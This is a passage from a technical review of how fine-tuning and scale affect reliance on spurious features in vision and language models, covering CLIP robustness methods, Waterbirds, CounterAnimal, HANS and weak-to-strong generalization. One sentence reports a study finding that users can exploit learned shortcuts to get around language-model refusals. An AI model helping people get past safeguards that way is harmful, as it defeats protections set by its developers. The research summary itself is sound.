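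*Surgical fine-tuning* updates only some layers. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested it on seven tasks and found that it matched or outperformed common fine-tuning methods. The best layers to update depended on how the new data differed from the old. For corrupted images, updating only the first few layers worked best.

The two-input network shows why the choice of layer matters. Suppose that the pretrained network correctly outputs *x*₁ + *x*₂, and then a faulty sensor halves *x*₁, so that the correct output becomes 2*x*₁ + *x*₂. The few new training examples vary only in *x*₁. All three options in the table fit them perfectly:

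| What fine-tuning updates | Final *v* | Final *b*₁ | Output for *x*₂ = 1 (correct: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer only | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Last layer only | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Both layers | 1.414 | 1.414 | 1.414 |

The fault is in the input, so changing the first layer repairs it without changing how the network handles *x*₂. If the correct output had doubled for both inputs, updating only the last layer would have been the right fix. Lee and colleagues prove that first-layer tuning can beat full fine-tuning in an idealised two-layer network. Their method needs some labelled data from the new conditions, whereas WiSE-FT and FLYP do not.

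### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still report gains for the older methods. In *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), average accuracy on ImageNet-V2, sketches and renditions was 60.4% for ordinary fine-tuning, 64.7% for FLYP and 66.6% for WiSE-FT. On two sets of naturally difficult photographs, ordinary fine-tuning averaged 39.4%, FLYP 50.9% and WiSE-FT 50.0%, all below zero-shot CLIP's 52.5%. The ImageNet accuracies for FLYP and WiSE-FT match those of Goyal and colleagues to the first decimal, so these may not be new runs.

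*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) claims to match the best existing methods and to beat others that update only the image network. But it takes its results for ordinary fine-tuning, FLYP and three newer methods from another paper. One of the three, CaRot, uses FLYP's loss and also trains the network to match the predictions of a copy whose weights are a running average of the network's weights. Since a small change in learning rate can shift accuracy on unfamiliar images by up to 8 points, differences of a point or two between separately tuned methods are weak evidence that one is better.

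*Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) tested WiSE-FT more independently, applying it with α = 0.5 to several fine-tuning methods. WiSE-FT improved all of them on DomainNet, where zero-shot CLIP is already strong, but made them worse on iWildCam, where zero-shot CLIP is weak. In the same paper, model soups narrowly beat the newly proposed method on both clean and corrupted CIFAR-100 images.

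On iWildCam, Goyal and colleagues found no gain from averaging after ordinary fine-tuning with ViT-B/16, but Wortsman and colleagues, who used a larger CLIP model, found that averaging raised macro F1 at new camera locations from 39.9% to 46.1%. Averaging probably helps only if the pretrained network is already good enough at the task. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) reports an extreme case of poor pretrained performance, in which zero-shot CLIP scored about 50% on tissue slides with two possible labels, no better than guessing.

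All of these recent comparisons use CLIP, often the ViT-B/16 version from 2021. The older methods still beat ordinary fine-tuning on that network, but the comparisons don't measure how large the gains would be for newer encoders after equal tuning. An encoder without a text network also lacks the zero-shot last layer that WiSE-FT needs. For such encoders, *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* trains a linear probe and averages it with the LP-FT network.

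### Keeping the spurious features too

Fine-tuning methods that keep a network close to its pretrained weights can preserve spurious preferences along with useful ones. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023) found several spurious preferences in a pretrained CLIP ResNet-50. The model's accuracy on pacifiers differed by 62.1 points depending on whether the photograph showed a baby, and it confused pacifiers with water bottles. Its accuracy on can openers differed by 45.2 points depending on whether a can was present. Pretrained CLIP also had large accuracy gaps between the Waterbirds groups. If ImageNet images have the same correlations, fine-tuning on them is unlikely to remove these preferences, and averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones would partly restore any that were removed.

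The shifted ImageNet sets can't show whether this happens, because they don't separate images by spurious feature. The FMOW satellite images allow a rough check, since researchers usually report accuracy in the worst region of the world. The table compares gains over ordinary fine-tuning in Goyal and colleagues' experiments:

| Method | Gain on the five unfamiliar ImageNet sets | Gain in the worst FMOW region |
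|---|---|---|
| Distance penalty | 3.1 points | 0.2 points |
| LP-FT | 5.7 points | 1.2 points |
| FLYP | 5.4 points | 2.1 points |
| Ordinary fine-tuning with weight averaging | 6.5 points | None |

The gains are much smaller on FMOW, where the method with the largest gain on ImageNet shows none. However, Wortsman and colleagues raised worst-region accuracy from 46.0% to 49.5% with the larger CLIP model and α = 0.5, so averaging can help the worst region too. FMOW can only partly replace a test with known spurious features, because regions differ in many ways at once.

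*StarFT* (2025) directly addresses spurious features and reports robustness on both shifted ImageNet sets and benchmarks with defined groups. This suggests that fine-tuning can keep CLIP's advantage on unfamiliar images while reducing its reliance on spurious features, provided the training objective accounts for them.

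## Do larger vision models rely less on spurious features?

Most of the recent comparisons of fine-tuning methods use small CLIP networks, and much larger vision models exist. If those models favoured core features from the start, special fine-tuning methods would matter less. But "larger" can refer to the number of parameters (the weights that training adjusts), the number or variety of pretraining images, or accuracy on ordinary test images.

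Parameter count, number of training images, variety of images and accuracy usually rise together, because developers tend to train bigger networks on more images from more sources, which produces better classifiers. Izmailov and colleagues' comparison of 78 pretrained networks, for example, varied architecture, size and data all at once. Accuracy has to be accounted for separately, as it is in effective robustness, because a better classifier makes fewer mistakes even if the background influences it as much as before. The experiments on CLIP's training data dealt with variety. The studies below mainly vary parameters and the number of images, and few of them vary only one.

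### Parameters and pretraining images on Waterbirds

Ghosal, Ming and Li (*Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, 2022) come close to separating the effects of model size and pretraining data. They fine-tuned vision transformers and convolutional networks, in three sizes each, on Waterbirds. One version of each network was pretrained on the standard ImageNet (1.3 million images) and another on ImageNet-21k (12.8 million). The table gives their worst-group accuracy.

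| Network | Parameters | Pretrained on ImageNet | Pretrained on ImageNet-21k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, tiny | 5.6 million | 41.8% | 71.7% |
| Transformer, small | 21.8 million | 46.7% | 85.5% |
| Transformer, base | 86.1 million | 44.6% | 89.3% |
| Convolutional, R50x1 | 23.5 million | 63.5% | 75.1% |
| Convolutional, R101x1 | 42.5 million | 64.9% | 77.5% |
| Convolutional, R50x3 | 211 million | 60.3% | 80.5% |

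Increasing model size helped more when the models were pretrained on the larger dataset, ImageNet-21k. From the smallest transformer to the largest, worst-group accuracy rose by 17.6 points with ImageNet-21k and by 2.8 points with ImageNet. For convolutional networks, it rose by 5.4 points with ImageNet-21k and fell by 3.2 points with ImageNet. Part of the 17.6-point gain arose because the smallest transformer never fitted the task, rather than because it relied on backgrounds. It classified only 81.6% of its worst group correctly even in the training set.

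The larger dataset helped every network, by 12 to 45 points. The figures for transformers somewhat overstate the effect of data, because the two versions also differed in how pretraining altered the images, such as by cropping or recolouring them. ImageNet-21k also covers many of the bird types in Waterbirds, so the extra images may have taught the networks about these birds in particular. On CelebA, where the classes are less familiar, the largest transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k beat the smallest by 5.5 points. The smallest transformer's results had a spread of 3.9 points over three runs.

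Ghosal and colleagues also changed the spurious feature directly by pasting each bird onto both a water and a land background, then counted how often a correct answer stayed the same. The base transformer gave the same answer for 93.9% of birds and the small one for 93.3%, so quadrupling the parameters made almost no difference. With standard ImageNet pretraining, the figures were 71.9% for the base model and 74.3% for the small one.

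Network size had opposite effects on transformers and convolutional networks when they were tested on landscapes without birds. A classifier that looks for birds should be less confident on these landscapes than on images with birds, so Ghosal and colleagues measured how well a confidence score separated the two. The AUC, which is 50% at chance, rose from 71.6% for the smallest transformer to 91.0% for the largest, but fell from 63.4% for the smallest convolutional network to 59.0% for the largest.

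The better networks still depended on the exceptions in the task's training data. When Ghosal and colleagues removed 90% of the waterbirds on land, the smallest convolutional network's worst-group accuracy fell almost to chance. The small transformer's fell more slowly, but still a long way. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that the transformers generalise better from the few exceptions. This doesn't mean that they would rely on the bird rather than the background if there were no exceptions.

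### How extra parameters can hurt

*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) had reported nearly the opposite. Enlarging networks that could already fit every training example made them worse on minority groups, even though average accuracy improved. The paper's explanation is that large networks can use the spurious feature for most examples and memorise the exceptions.

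A small extension of the two-feature layer shows how this works and when pretraining could prevent it. The extension adds one entry for each training example, which has strength *m* for that example and is zero for all other inputs. These entries represent the many units in a large network that respond to details of individual images. The squared strengths of these units add up, so having more of them makes *m*² larger.

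Starting from zero, gradient descent on the squared error finds the weights that fit all *n* examples with the smallest sum of squares. If the two shared features leave an error *e*ᵢ on example *i*, its private weight must be *e*ᵢ/*m* in size to make up the difference. Training therefore minimises

*w*₁² + *w*₂² + (1/*m*²) Σᵢ *e*ᵢ²

Multiplying by *m*²/*n* turns this into the average squared error plus a ridge penalty of strength *r* = *m*²/*n*. The private entries are zero on new images, so the network makes exactly the same predictions on them as a ridge-penalised layer would. The capacity to memorise therefore acts like a penalty on learning the shared features properly.

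For *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, *r* passes the earlier threshold of about 0.24 when each of 100 training examples has more than about 24 private entries of strength 1, and the model then gets conflicting inputs wrong. There is no such threshold for *a* = 3 and *b* = 1. Extra parameters are therefore harmful when the spurious feature is stronger in the representation, and pretraining prevents this harm only if it makes the spurious feature the weaker one.

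Ghosal and colleagues' results fit this account, since increasing model size stopped helping exactly where pretraining was weaker. They don't confirm it, because nobody measured the strengths of the bird and background features in those networks, and fine-tuning also changes the earlier layers.

### More images and the gap with human vision

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) provides the broadest evidence on the effect of the number of training images. It compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes and photographs with added noise. The models' training sets ranged from 1 million images to almost 1 billion. Larger training sets raised accuracy the most, more than advanced architectures did. Standard convolutional networks trained on 14 million to 940 million images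 beat a vision transformer trained on 1 million. The best models were more accurate than people, who saw each picture for a fifth of a second.

Most of these tests measure resistance to distortion, such as blur or low contrast, and have no spurious feature that competes with the object. The exception is the set of shape-texture images, which measures shape bias. Several kinds of model, including vision transformers, relied on shape more than ordinary convolutional networks did, but none matched people. In 2023, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters came closest to the human preference for shape of any model reported up to then. Because it was both very large and trained on a very large dataset, this result can't separate the effect of model size from that of dataset size.

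A preference for shape doesn't guarantee robustness either. Geirhos and colleagues measured some of the highest shape biases in networks trained to withstand tiny pixel changes, but the stronger this training was, the more ordinary distortions reduced the networks' accuracy. Rotating the images by 90 degrees lowered it by 50%.

Geirhos and colleagues also checked whether models and people made mistakes on the same images. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 90.5% of images by chance. *Error consistency* is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most there could be:

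(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two observers agree on 93% of images, this gives (0.93 − 0.905)/0.095, or about 0.26. On five sets, including sketches, silhouettes and the shape-texture images, more accurate models also made more human-like mistakes, and models trained on large datasets did best. On the other 12, models surpassed human accuracy, but their mistakes did not become more human-like.

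The models mostly made the same mistakes. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on similar data find the same shortcuts, whatever their architecture. Consistent with this, two different architectures trained on ImageNet made more similar mistakes than one architecture trained once on ImageNet and once on its stylised version. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) ranks each class's images by how strongly they show spurious features, then compares the accuracy of 89 models at the top and bottom of the ranking. Classes with a large accuracy gap in one model tended to have a large gap in another, with an average correlation of 0.69. Much of the reliance on spurious features therefore seems to come from the training data, which adding parameters doesn't change.

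### Animals on uncommon backgrounds

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, tested CLIP models on CounterAnimal, a dataset of 13,100 photographs of 45 kinds of animal from the wildlife site iNaturalist. They labelled the backgrounds by hand and ran a small CLIP model, ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, on all the photographs. For each animal, they kept the background on which this model did best and the one on which it did worst, provided its accuracy on the two differed by more than 5 points. For example, it recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass. For most of the animals they checked, the harder background was the rarer one in a search of LAION's images.

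The table shows zero-shot results for five models trained on the same 2 billion LAION images, in order of size. The last column gives the odds of a correct answer on the easier backgrounds divided by the odds on the harder ones.

| Model | Easier backgrounds | Harder backgrounds | Drop in points | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 2.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 2.4 |
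| ViT-H/14 | 85.7% | 73.1% | 12.6 | 2.2 |
| ViT-G/14 | 86.8% | 73.3% | 13.5 | 2.4 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 2.1 |

Wang and colleagues conclude from the drops that larger models are more robust. The drop in points almost halved, but the odds ratio, calculated here from their figures, fell only from 2.4 to 2.1. If a harder background divided the largest model's odds by 2.4, as it did for the smallest, the drop would still shrink to 13.0 points, only because the largest model is more accurate to begin with. Higher accuracy therefore explains about three-quarters of the improvement. This estimate is rough because it uses averages over classes of very different difficulty. Wang and colleagues also report that their conclusion holds for effective robustness, so some benefit of size probably remains.

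They examined the pretraining data separately. DataComp and DFN in the next table are collections of web images strictly filtered for quality.

| Pretraining data | ViT-B/16: drop | ViT-B/16: ratio of odds | ViT-L/14: drop | ViT-L/14: ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION, 400 million | 20.9 | 2.5 | 17.6 | 2.5 |
| LAION, 2 billion | 20.0 | 2.4 | 16.0 | 2.4 |
| OpenAI, 400 million | 16.5 | 2.1 | 15.1 | 2.5 |
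| DataComp, 1 billion | 16.1 | 2.3 | 9.4 | 2.1 |
| DFN, 2 billion | 14.4 | 2.4 | 10.2 | 2.4 |

Training on five times as many LAION images reduced the drop by only 1 or 2 points. Training on filtered data reduced it by about 4 to 7 points compared with LAION's 2 billion images, and Wang and colleagues recommend better data over more data. The odds ratio again changed much less. Filtering made the models better at recognising animals on both kinds of background, but whether it made them less sensitive to the background is less clear.

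Networks trained on ImageNet did better than CLIP. A ResNet-50 dropped by 15.4 points, while a CLIP ViT-L/14 with almost the same accuracy on the easier backgrounds dropped by 17.6. The best ImageNet network, a ConvNeXt, dropped by only 7.7. Wang and colleagues had chosen the backgrounds that misled a CLIP model, however, so they repeated the procedure with a ResNet-50 in its place. These are the drops on the two versions of the test:

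| Model | Backgrounds that mislead CLIP | Backgrounds that mislead a ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 15.4 | 27.7 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 10.0 | 18.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet | 7.7 | 12.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, LAION-400M | 17.6 | 17.1 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14, LAION-2B | 10.6 | 12.4 |

Each kind of model looks worse on the test built from the mistakes of its own kind. Part of this comes from real differences in what the models learn from their training sets, and part comes from selection, because a model does badly on some backgrounds partly by chance. The wording of the prompt also mattered, since the ViT-B/32's drop shrank from 30.2 points to 23.5 when Wang and colleagues averaged over 80 prompts instead of using the one used to select the photographs. Selection also affects comparisons of size, because a large CLIP model may score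 differently from the small one used to build the test simply by making different mistakes.

The drops may also have causes other than the background. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) used a method that isolates the animal from its background. For two of the strongest CLIP models, a gap between the two groups of photographs remained, at about 10 points for the model trained on DataComp and 6 for the one trained on DFN. If the method works as intended, the background can't explain these gaps. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes CLIP's errors on CounterAnimal mainly to unusual viewpoints, the animal's apparent size and confusion between similar species. For instance, an animal photographed against the sky is often flying and far away. The strongest models may therefore rely on backgrounds less than their drops suggest, but CounterAnimal can't measure how much less.

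Another test avoids the problem by using pictures that contain the spurious feature without the object. *From What to How* (2025) measured how well CLIP models tell members of a class from such pictures. The pictures included 50 kinds that Neuhaus and colleagues had identified in ImageNet for their Spurious ImageNet tests. Larger CLIP models did better, but they were also better at telling members of the class from unrelated pictures, so the gain may come from recognising the class more reliably in general.

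### More data can add shortcuts

A larger dataset can contain stronger spurious correlations than a smaller one. *Invisible Shortcuts*, an August 2026 study by Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, examines the traces that cameras and image compression leave in the pixels. These traces are invisible to people but can predict what a picture shows. In LAION, for instance, pictures with captions about football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

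To measure how much such a trace interferes with recognition, Stojnić and colleagues classified test images by their nearest neighbours in a frozen representation. In one condition, images of the correct class had the same compression settings as the test image, and images of other classes had different settings. The other condition reversed this. The difference in accuracy between the two conditions would be zero for a representation unaffected by compression settings.

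In all four architectures, networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k were more sensitive to these traces than networks pretrained on ImageNet. Compression settings were also more closely associated with class in ImageNet-21k (0.067 on a scale from 0 to 1) than in ImageNet (0.047). Both values are small, and the datasets differ in other ways, so Stojnić and colleagues tested the cause directly. They recompressed ImageNet so that each class had its own settings in a chosen share of images. The larger this share was, the more the trained networks relied on compression, and the easier it was to identify some other traces, such as the make of the camera, from their representations.

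In a second experiment, Stojnić and colleagues held the amount of data constant, training CLIP-style models on three sets of 6.4 million LAION images in which the association between camera settings and caption topics was 0.396, 0.255 and 0.166. The models trained on the set with the strongest association were the most easily distracted by camera traces and the worst at ordinary recognition. Those trained on the set with the weakest association were the best at recognition.

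Moving from ImageNet to ImageNet-21k raised both worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and sensitivity to camera traces. More images can make a core feature and an unrelated spurious one easier to learn at the same time, so whether more data helps depends on which correlations come with it. The training method matters too. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet became far less sensitive to the traces when Stojnić and colleagues randomly blurred and recoloured its training images or turned them grey.

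The training method can also matter more than the amount of data. According to *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), a CLIP model trained on 400 million image-text pairs recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but only 70.1% on land. CLIPpy, a modified version trained on 12 million pairs, was less sensitive to the background.

### Sizes within one family of vision-language models

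Vision-language models answer questions about images and come in families whose members differ mainly in size. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 15 of these models on questions where a cue points to a wrong answer. In one example, a person is holding an umbrella, which suggests rain, but the sun is visible.

Yang and colleagues started from 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and then human reviewers selected those where a spurious cue seemed to have caused the error. For each of these, Yang and colleagues generated ten images with the cue and ten without it. They kept the 124 questions on which at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points less accurate with the cue. The table gives accuracy on the original images, on the generated images with the cue, and on random questions from the same sources. Guessing would give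 an accuracy of 40.7%.

| Model | Original images | Generated images with cue | Random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 11 billion parameters | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 90 billion | 31.5% | 38.1% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 33.9% | 42.8% | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 billion | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 21.8% | 23.4% | 73.6% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |

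The larger Llama did worse than the smaller one on misleading images and better on random questions. The larger Qwen did slightly better on the original images and no better on the generated ones. On the original images, the differences amount to eight of the 124 questions for Llama and five for Qwen, so it is safest to conclude that size made no clear difference.

Building the benchmark from GPT-4o's mistakes distorts the ranking. GPT-4o has one of the lowest scores on the original images but one of the highest on new images with the same cues. OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of its two models, so they don't help show the effect of size. Training data had a much larger effect than size. After Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen on some of the generated images, its accuracy on questions with other cues rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its accuracy on ordinary questions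 fell by about 14 points.

These models date from 2023 to 2025. Two audits from 2026 cover newer models but don't isolate spurious features by size. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) applied 49 kinds of distortion, most at three strengths, to the images given to 11 models, including several sizes from each of three families. They divided the accuracy lost to each distortion by the accuracy the model gained from having an image at all. On a visual perception test, the Qwen3-VL models with 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters had average losses of 3.9%, 5.2% and 3.5% by this measure. On a reasoning test, the losses were −6.8%, 4.7% and 12.1%, so the distortions slightly helped the smallest model. The InternVL3.5 models showed no steady trend on the reasoning test. Saxena and colleagues conclude that robustness doesn't follow parameter count, though the count itself is ambiguous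 for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, which uses only 3 billion parameters at a time.

*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* includes one real spurious feature, misleading words written on or over the objects in a picture. SigLIP2 models did best in nearly all the tests. This is a reason to prefer them to the audit's CLIP models, but the two families differ in training data and loss as well as size, so the result doesn't show which difference made SigLIP2 better.

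### A measurement that would settle it

None of these studies shows that scale makes core features easier relative to spurious ones. Many show that larger models make fewer mistakes when the spurious feature is misleading, but that can happen when both features become easier to the same degree.

In the two-feature layer with 5% exceptions, suppose that a small model has *a* = 1 and *b* = 3 and a larger one has *a* = 2 and *b* = 6. The spurious feature is three times as strong as the core one in both. Doubling the strengths makes learning four times as fast, so the large model classifies conflicting inputs correctly from *t* = 0.8, compared with *t* = 3.2 for the small one. If training stops at *t* = 1, the small model gets every conflicting input wrong and the large one gets them all right. The large model would look much more robust, although the relative ease of the two features is the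 same in both models.

When the exceptions are removed from the training data, the core share of a last layer trained from zero ends at 0.1 for both models. A fair test would therefore train a new last layer on frozen representations, using images in which object and background always match, and then count how often its predictions follow the object when the two conflict. Swapping the roles of object and background, as Kirichenko and colleagues did with birds and backgrounds, would guard against a dataset in which one feature is clearer. The test images must also not be selected from one model's mistakes.

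Comparing models that differ in size but share their pretraining data and training method would isolate the effect of parameter count. Training one architecture on random samples of different sizes from a single source would isolate the effect of the number of images. Measuring how many examples or training steps a probe needs to learn each feature separately would then show whether the core feature had become easier to learn or the spurious one harder. Ghosal and colleagues tracked accuracy during training for one small transformer on Waterbirds. It reached its final average accuracy after about 30 passes through the data, but its final accuracy on the exceptions to the spurious correlation only after about 50. Curves like these for each model size and pretraining set would be more informative than final accuracies.

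Testing whether larger models rely less on spurious features has to include training on a task, because zero-shot accuracy doesn't predict which features a model will rely on after training. Wang and colleagues placed nine kinds of object on coloured backgrounds. Changing the background colours lowered a CLIP model's zero-shot accuracy only from 73.1% to 71.2%. They then fine-tuned the model, using CLIP's own loss, on images in which 80% of each class shared one background colour. Accuracy rose to 97.9% on images with the usual colours and fell to 21.0% on images with other classes' colours.

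## What language models find simple after pretraining

A language model's fine-tuning data can also fit more than one rule. In Warstadt and colleagues' experiments, models with more pretraining needed fewer counterexamples before they preferred a grammatical rule to one based on surface features. On ordinary text tasks, the rule a model learns also depends on counterexamples. In two other cases, pretraining seems to determine which rule the model learns when the labels fit both, or even when they fit the wrong one better.

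### Learning from exceptions

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on MultiNLI. When the two sentences in a MultiNLI pair share most of their words, the second usually follows from the first, so word overlap is a spurious feature. They tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs built from templates to have high overlap. For example, "the actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" contains every word of "the manager saw the tourists" but does not imply it. In half of the pairs the second sentence follows from the first, so a model that used only overlap would score 50%.

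The second task was to decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. Its test set, PAWS, contains pairs that share nearly all their words but often differ in meaning.

| Model | Pretraining text | MultiNLI | HANS | Quora | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, random weights | None | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT-base | 16 GB | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
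| BERT-large | 16 GB | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 160 GB | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 160 GB | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

Pretraining, larger model size and more pretraining text all helped on HANS, but even RoBERTa-large may have got only about 54% of the misleading pairs right, assuming it made no mistakes on the others. None of the three clearly helped on PAWS.

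MultiNLI's 393,000 training pairs include 727 exceptions, in which every word of the second sentence appears in the first but the second doesn't follow. To test whether the gains on HANS came from such pairs, Tu and colleagues removed pairs without entailment from the training data, starting with those that had the most word overlap. Accuracy on HANS fell as they removed more. Once they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most of the pretrained models did no better than guessing, just like models without pretraining. Removing the same number of pairs at random had no such effect. Since 6.4% is about 25,000 pairs, far more than the 727 exceptions, the models had apparently also learned from pairs with high but incomplete overlap.

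So pretraining let these models learn more from the few examples that contradicted the overlap cue, much as Ghosal and colleagues found for vision transformers on Waterbirds, but it did not make the models ignore overlap.

The Quora data contain only 247 exceptions with identical words, and those are harder to learn from. When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned the models directly on 11,990 examples of each kind, accuracy on HANS quickly reached 100%, while accuracy on PAWS rose slowly to around 90%. These learning curves measure how easy the core rule is to learn, but not how easy the competing overlap rule is.

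Exceptions also took longer to learn. Accuracy on MultiNLI levelled off after about three passes through the data, but accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. An earlier study that trained BERT-base for the usual few passes reported 53.8% on HANS, compared with 62.5% after longer training, so too little training can partly explain why a model seems to lack a preference.

### Choosing a rule from 16 examples

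Fine-tuning mixes the effects of pretraining with those of the new data. *In-context learning*, in which a model infers a task from examples in its prompt, leaves the weights unchanged, so if two rules fit the examples equally well, a preference for one of them must come from earlier training.

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) studied two versions of GPT-3: the original model and one that had also gone through instruction tuning, which trains a model to carry out written requests. They prompted each model with 16 labelled examples that fitted two rules, then tested it on 1,200 examples where the rules disagreed.

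On film and restaurant reviews, both versions relied much more on sentiment than on features such as length or final punctuation. On toxic comments, neither clearly relied on one kind of feature more than the other. The two versions differed on MultiNLI, and the table gives the share of conflicting examples on which each model followed the alternative feature rather than the relation between the two sentences.

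| Alternative feature | Original GPT-3 | Instruction-tuned GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Genre: government or fiction | 87.9% | 28.7% |
| Genre: government or telephone | 89.1% | 39.5% |
| Word overlap | 69.5% | 39.2% |
| Length of the second sentence | 52.3% | 27.3% |
| Negation words | 41.9% | 34.7% |

Si and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning had exposed the second model to similar tasks. The two models also had different pretraining data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of instruction tuning.

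Some preferences were easy to override. Replacing the labels 0 and 1 with the names of the genres raised the instruction-tuned model's use of genre (government or fiction) from 28.7% to 95.5%. Word overlap was much harder to bring out. An instruction to use it did not help, and replacing eight of the 16 examples with ones that only the overlap rule could explain raised its use from 39.2% to 51.9%. This experiment measures which feature a model uses, and the effect of counterexamples roughly indicates how strong the preference is. Si and colleagues leave open how the preferences arise from pretraining.

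### Size and shortcuts in later models

Larger models did better on HANS, but more recent results show no steady trend with size. The three Tülu 3 open language models have 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and share the same fine-tuning data. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tested whether they had picked up accidental correlations from that data, such as a link between the phrase "Write a Python function" and the way an answer begins. All three had, and the smallest was affected most consistently, but the paper found no obvious pattern with size.

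*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned Llama models on data with either 10% or 90% spurious examples. The figures below are for one instruction-following task and for direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

| Llama model | Accuracy, 10% spurious | Accuracy, 90% spurious | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
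| 3 billion parameters | 37.4% | 35.8% | 1.6 |
| 8 billion | 40.4% | 37.2% | 3.2 |
| 70 billion | 42.4% | 38.2% | 4.2 |

The largest model was the most accurate in both conditions but lost the most accuracy. With ordinary supervised fine-tuning on 90% spurious data, the order reversed, with 33.8% for the smallest model and 31.4% for the largest. Differences this small on a single task are weak evidence of any effect of model size.

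For leading commercial models, it is hard even to show that a failure comes from a learned shortcut. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that language models rely on accidental links between sentence structure and subject area, and that users can exploit these links to get around refusals. The paper describes its results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 as speculative because it could not confirm that these models had trained on the dataset containing the links. It did not test reasoning models.

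### Students that outperform their teachers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied training labels that fit the wrong rule better than the right one. They fine-tuned a small model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels and used it to label new examples. Then they fine-tuned a larger model, the strong student, on those labels, mistakes included. Another copy of the larger model, fine-tuned on correct labels, gave a ceiling. They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

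(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 50% of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that learned to reproduce its supervisor's answers exactly would fit every training label but recover none of that gap.

The models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. The students nearly always beat their supervisors, but by very different amounts:

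| Task | Share of the gap recovered by ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 22 language classification tasks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the two models were close in size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% |

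Burns and colleagues hypothesize that the intended concept is already *salient* in the pretrained student, so the weak labels only have to elicit it. In the terms used so far, the correct rule would be less predictive of the labels than the supervisor's answers but more available. The two-feature layer shows what should then happen. Suppose the label is the supervisor's answer *s*, which matches the correct answer *c* 80% of the time. With *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, the student at first gives the correct answer wherever *c* and *s* conflict, but after about *t* = 0.74 it copies the supervisor, and in the end it uses only *s*. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, it copies the supervisor from the first step.

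The accuracy of real students much larger than their supervisors often rose and then fell in a similar way, sometimes within a single pass through the data. Stopping training at peak accuracy, which requires correct labels, raised the share of the performance gap recovered by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks and 5 on ChatGPT preferences. A practical remedy was an extra loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradict the labels. For the largest student and the smallest supervisor, this raised the median share recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

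The direct evidence for salience is more mixed. On a subset of the language tasks, a linear probe trained on correct labels reached an average of 72%, compared with 82% for fine-tuning, so the pretrained representation did not fully expose the intended concepts. Fine-tuning the model on the weak labels first raised the accuracy of a probe trained on correct labels to 78%. Training on faulty labels therefore made the correct answer easier to decode, as training on biased data had done for BERT on MultiNLI.

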